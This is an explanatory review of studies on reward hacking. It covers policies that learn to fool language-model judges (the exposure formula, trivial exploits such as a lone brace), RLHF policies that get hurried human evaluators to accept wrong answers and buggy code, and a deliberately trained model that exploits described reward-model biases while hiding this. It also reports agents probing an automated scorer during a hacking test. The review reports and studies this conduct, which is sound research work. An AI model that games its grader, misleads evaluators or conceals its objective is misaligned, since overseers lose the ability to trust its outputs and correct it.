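Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at fooling a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Policies rewarded for correct answers scored much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but this gap was much smaller for policies rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit the same flaws in a judge on nearly every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. One would expect this of systematic errors, and it implies that a small number of exploitable problems may be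 enough to teach a policy to fool the judge.

### Which loopholes a policy finds

Neither the policy's size nor the judge's accuracy shows which particular flaw a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from two numbers measured before training: how often the policy already produces an exploit, and how often the judge accepts it. The same two quantities drive the earlier arithmetic about invented sources. Lyu and colleagues call their product the exposure:

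exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the exploit × probability that the judge accepts it

This is how many times per step the policy would initially earn a reward for the exploit. The experiments used 256 answers per step.

They studied 14 types of worthless answer to mathematics problems, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Some judges accepted these answers even though, unlike Wang's judges, they had the reference answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it.

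On its own, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore added each type to the model's fine-tuning data, as 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and changed the shares between runs. This let them vary how often the policy used an exploit without changing the judge.

The 33 main runs with planted exploits gave 462 combinations of run and exploit. Lyu and colleagues counted the policy as exploiting the judge only when the share of evaluation answers that successfully used an exploit had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in only 14 combinations, spread over 12 runs. In all 12 runs, the first exploit to reach this threshold had the highest exposure. It was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy used most often in only 2.

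Six more runs tested the formula with only two planted exploits, chosen so that the policy used one more often while the judge accepted the other more readily. The table shows one of these runs, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge.

| Exploit | Share of the policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 |

The policy exploited the brace first, at step 40, although the judge was more likely to accept "Thought process:". In all six of these runs, the policy first used the exploit with the higher exposure.

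Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Training compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Once the brace makes up most of the answers, the average reward is high, so only an exploit that the judge accepts even more often can still become more common. In this run, "Thought process:" reached the threshold at step 50 and had replaced the brace by step 300.

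A policy can also fail to exploit a flaw in its grader. The largest judge in the study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters and accepted a lone brace as the correct answer to about 85% of problems. In one run, Lyu and colleagues planted the brace in only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples. At that rate, the policy would earn about 256 × 0.003 × 0.85 = 0.65 rewards per step for the brace. In the main runs, no exploit took hold when this number, its exposure, was below 1.92. The researchers predicted before training that the policy would not exploit this judge, and over 300 steps it didn't.

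These results complicate the explanation based on judge accuracy. The judge R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with extra training in checking answers. It was more accurate than the original model on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

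This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang's results. Wang's policies fooled their judges with ordinary wrong solutions, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary solutions was relevant. The policy of Lyu and colleagues used strings that rarely appear among ordinary answers, and accuracy on those answers is a poor guide to how a judge treats a brace. To find out how safe a judge is, a developer would have to test it on the kinds of exploits the policy is likely to produce.

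The difficulty of the problems also mattered. All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. None occurred on problems it had usually solved. The training method scores answers in groups of eight, and if the judge accepts a share q of a group, each accepted answer gets a push of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The push toward an exploit is about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight answers the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. An exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly when the policy has few honest ways to earn the reward. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

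Lyu and colleagues used only one policy, but their account suggests that greater capability could both increase and reduce exploitation. A policy that can predict its judge might start with a higher exposure, but one that is better at the task would solve more problems honestly and so gain less from each exploit. Which effect is larger would depend on the task, and a simple trend with model size would be surprising.

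Blocking one known exploit delayed exploitation only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues rejected the exploit that had appeared first in two of their runs, the policy moved to a different one, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

### Predicting when exploitation takes over

How often a policy exploits loopholes before training is a weaker predictor of how soon exploitation becomes common when the training method also changes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes in the scoring, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. It records when at least half of a policy's answers exploited a loophole. A policy that exploited loopholes more often before training could take longer to reach that point than one that had hardly exploited them at all.

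This is compatible with the results on exposure. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits that competed within the same run, so everything else was equal. Deng and colleagues compared different runs, and even with the same starting policy, the timing of exploitation changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem. Exploitation began earlier when more answers were sampled per problem, or when the problems went from easy to hard.

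Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how often a model in training gives correct, exploiting and other answers to each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model from only a sample of the larger model's answers before training. Its predictions of the typical time until exploitation took over were off by 11.3%. The larger model's behaviour therefore seems to have changed during training in much the same way as the smaller one's, at least for these loopholes. They also used the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems, which let them train for almost twice as long before exploitation took over.

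## Human evaluators, and a model taught its grader's biases

The graders in these experiments were formulas, reward models and language-model judges. Developers often use such graders in place of people, so it matters whether a policy that has learned to fool them also fools people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training policies with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using automatic rewards, and then paying people to check the policies' answers. People accepted many more wrong answers after the training than before, although other researchers later found serious problems with the setup.

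A policy trained this way has to discover its grader's errors by trial. Other researchers have given documents describing such errors to a model and then trained it to exploit them.

### Rewards that imitate a human evaluator

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. One came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy chose one and argued for it. The other task came from APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

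The policies had 7 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned them on existing answers or programs, then trained them with reinforcement learning on one of three rewards:

- a task-specific reward model for the reading questions, trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments
- a general reward model for the same questions, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models
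- for programming, a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise

The programming reward came from a pilot study. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators worked. Most ran the program on simple inputs, with an average of 2.4 tests per program. The reward, based on two easy tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated less closely with the verdicts, at 0.49.

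### What people accepted before and after training

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students experienced in Python checked the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the policy before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

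Correctness hardly changed with any of the three rewards, but the evaluators' verdicts did.

| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. After the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

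These figures also show how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. If correctness stays the same, each additional wrong output that people approve raises approval and the error rate equally, while each additional right output they approve raises approval and lowers the error rate by the same amount. Averaging the changes in approval and error rate therefore gives the increase in approved wrong outputs. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14.4 points, so practically all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points but total approval rose by only 6.0, so people must have approved fewer right answers than before.

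The evaluators were often sure of their mistakes. On the reading task, training increased the share of wrong answers that they marked as correct with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the evaluators knew how easy it is to miss a bug in a program.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, correctness improved and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less, so reinforcement learning doesn't have this effect with every reward. On the reading task, the rise was smaller partly because the policy had no incentive to improve its arguments, which often left evaluators unsure.

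### What the persuasive wrong answers looked like

The reading policy invented evidence before and after training. Before training, its evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might defend one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot. In one example, the policy supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with a long quotation full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

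Some arguments selectively quoted real lines from the passage. One question asked whether the Belphins, the rulers in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. The trained policy wrongly answered aliens and quoted lines that seemed to support this. The evaluator found the evidence sufficient.

Before training, the policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the policy had never seen those tests. In one example, the evaluator caught the wrong program from before training, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the one from after training, which passed only 26.8%.

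The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (separately named pieces of code) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied more on their tests, which the programs were likely to pass. The programs contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The policy could acquire all of these habits without aiming to mislead people. A reward for passing two easy tests favours programs that handle easy inputs, and people mostly tried easy inputs.

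### Hurried evaluators

One could object that anyone would make mistakes under these time limits. A person reading about 240 words a minute can get through roughly a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so an evaluator has to rely heavily on the argument.

The limits were the same before and after training, so they alone can't explain the increase. Wen and colleagues also found no drop in effort. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the reward, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

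More time would still probably have reduced the effect. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can answer them given enough time. A programmer with a whole day would test the programs on harder inputs, and many of the wrong ones would fail. The researchers didn't test a longer limit, and they acknowledge that they didn't vary the evaluators' ability either.

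They defend the time limits as realistic, because much of the feedback that companies use comes from untrained, anonymous people who may spend only a minute on a comparison. This defence is reasonable for present-day ratings. A short time limit can also make an easy task resemble one that people can't check at all, such as the million lines of code in the example from Burns and colleagues. The resemblance is imperfect, though, because the evaluators could have found the errors with more time.

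### A reward model that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) raise a more serious objection to the training setup. They examined the study's code and found that neither reward model received the passage when scoring answers. With only a question, two options and an argument, a reward model can't check whether the answer is right, but it can still reward an argument that sounds convincing.

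The policy also had too little information. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the policies chose the same letter for about 98% of questions. The published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

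They then repaired this experiment by giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer policy model, Llama 3.1 8B, which can process longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

In another run, they again removed most of the passage but kept the other changes. The policy learned little, and its accuracy stayed near chance. Accuracy had fallen as the reward rose when they repeated the original setup, but it didn't in this run. Access to the passage therefore strongly affected what the policy learned, but the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered. They didn't test those two changes separately.

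Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Their results don't rule out that a policy that is right 72% of the time has also become more persuasive when it is wrong.

The programming experiment had smaller flaws. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The programming experiment is therefore the stronger evidence that a policcan learn to get people to accept wrong work, although its reward was deliberately designed to imitate the evaluators' habits.

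Wen and colleagues replied in a section printed with the critique. They wanted to simulate flawed supervision, so they regard the reward models' flaws as part of the design. They left out the passage because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. Popular training software commonly cuts texts short, they argue, and many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They also point out that they never instructed the policy to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception.

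The reply supports their claim that the deception was unintended, but not their description of the training as standard practice. Although they were hurried, the human evaluators had the passage and could look up a quotation, while the reward models could not. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but the main text never mentions the omission. In a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another copy of the critique, a reader objects that papers citing the study had assumed its setup was natural.

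The human results still show that a policy whose reward couldn't detect its errors can mislead people. The critique shows that the outcome can change when honest answers are more likely to earn the reward. This fits the results of Lyu and colleagues, who found exploitation only on problems the policy rarely solved.

### Later studies with human graders

No study from 2026 appears to have trained a policy and then measured how well people could grade it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) still describes the work of Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier result. Researchers have continued to test whether exploitation carries over to a new grader, but they have used language models as the graders. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a policy trained against three judges also fooled a fourth more often.

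*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used human judges but didn't train a policy. People judged AI answers that came with different kinds of explanation. The study measures false trust, which is the share of the answers a person accepts that are wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%.

False trust was very high when the explanation gave only an answer's merits, and lowest when it gave both merits and demerits. The evaluators in the reading experiment saw only an argument for the policy's choice, so a counterargument might have helped them. The debate method of Kenton and colleagues provides counterarguments by training the policy to criticise answers too. But the benefit may be smaller after training, because explanations from a policy trained to win approval are harder to assess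 than explanations that were never optimized against human judges.

### A model trained on descriptions of its grader's biases

A model can learn its grader's weaknesses from the scores it receives or from a written description of them. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model such a description for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study in which four teams then investigated the model's concealed objective.

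Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), in *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, made a public version from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study it. The account on Anthropic's research blog explains that the replication followed the same three training stages as the original:

1. The model trained on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. The documents were ordinary text rather than conversations, to imitate additional pretraining.
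2. It then trained on demonstrations of the behaviours that those biases favour.
3. Finally, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, taught it not to disclose what it was doing.

If the model exploits a bias shown in the demonstrations, it may just be copying them. A bias left out of the demonstrations is a better test, because to exploit it the model has to combine what the documents describe with the general habit it learned from the demonstrations. Anthropic reports that tests of this kind showed the model had internalized the objective of exploiting reward-model biases and no longer depended on the particular examples.

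*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small addition to a model, called an introspection adapter, that trains it to describe behaviours it has learned. When researchers added one to the public model and asked 100 general questions, the model described 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one it had generalized to without direct training. The adapter can miss behaviours that are present, so the model may have exploited more than 16 biases.

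Researchers deliberately produced this behaviour by giving the model descriptions of the grader's biases, demonstrating how to exploit them and training it to hide the exploitation. The result therefore shows what a model can do when it knows a grader's errors, but not how often ordinary training would produce such behaviour. It also doesn't show what effect the descriptions would have had without the demonstrations.

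To examine that question, researchers at OpenAI fine-tune a model on synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks written as though some claim about its grader were true, then measure whether its behaviour changes to suit the grader. They call this sensitivity reward-seeking. They prefer this method to putting the information in the prompt because a model may distrust claims it finds there.

However, a prompt can sometimes be enough. One model, late in its training, was asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data indicating that the grader rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It didn't need to try odd and even numbers to see which scored better. A single example doesn't show how common this is.

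A model can also look for information about its grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

### Trial and description compared

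Trial-and-error training can reinforce only the exploits a model already produces, but a model that has read about a grader's error can exploit it on the first attempt.

Learning a grader's biases by trial and error has an advantage over reading a description of them, because the reward filters out exploits that don't work. A description may be false or apply to a different grader, in which case the model may give a worse answer and gain nothing from it. Because a description need not match the grader, the OpenAI method can change what a model believes about the grader without changing the grader.

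The two kinds of exploitation may also require different detection methods. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that works well on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe identified the sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%, but it did little better than guessing on the policy that had learned by trial and error. That policy's activations may not have encoded that its answers were wrong. A policy can learn to write programs that pass easy tests without representing the inputs on which they fail.

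A model trained to exploit described biases must represent something about them, which gives researchers more to look for. But attempts to expose the public version through conversation alone failed. The adapter in *Introspection Adapters* revealed many of the model's individual habits but never got it to state that it was optimizing for reward-model scores. Someone could find and correct a few of those habits and still leave the objective in place.

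The two routes can also combine. If a model has learned from pretraining data how people judge arguments, as the human simulator argument supposes, it may produce persuasive wrong answers more often from the start. Researchers could test this by giving a model accurate descriptions of its evaluators' habits, but no demonstrations, and measuring whether it learns to fool the evaluators sooner than a model without the descriptions.
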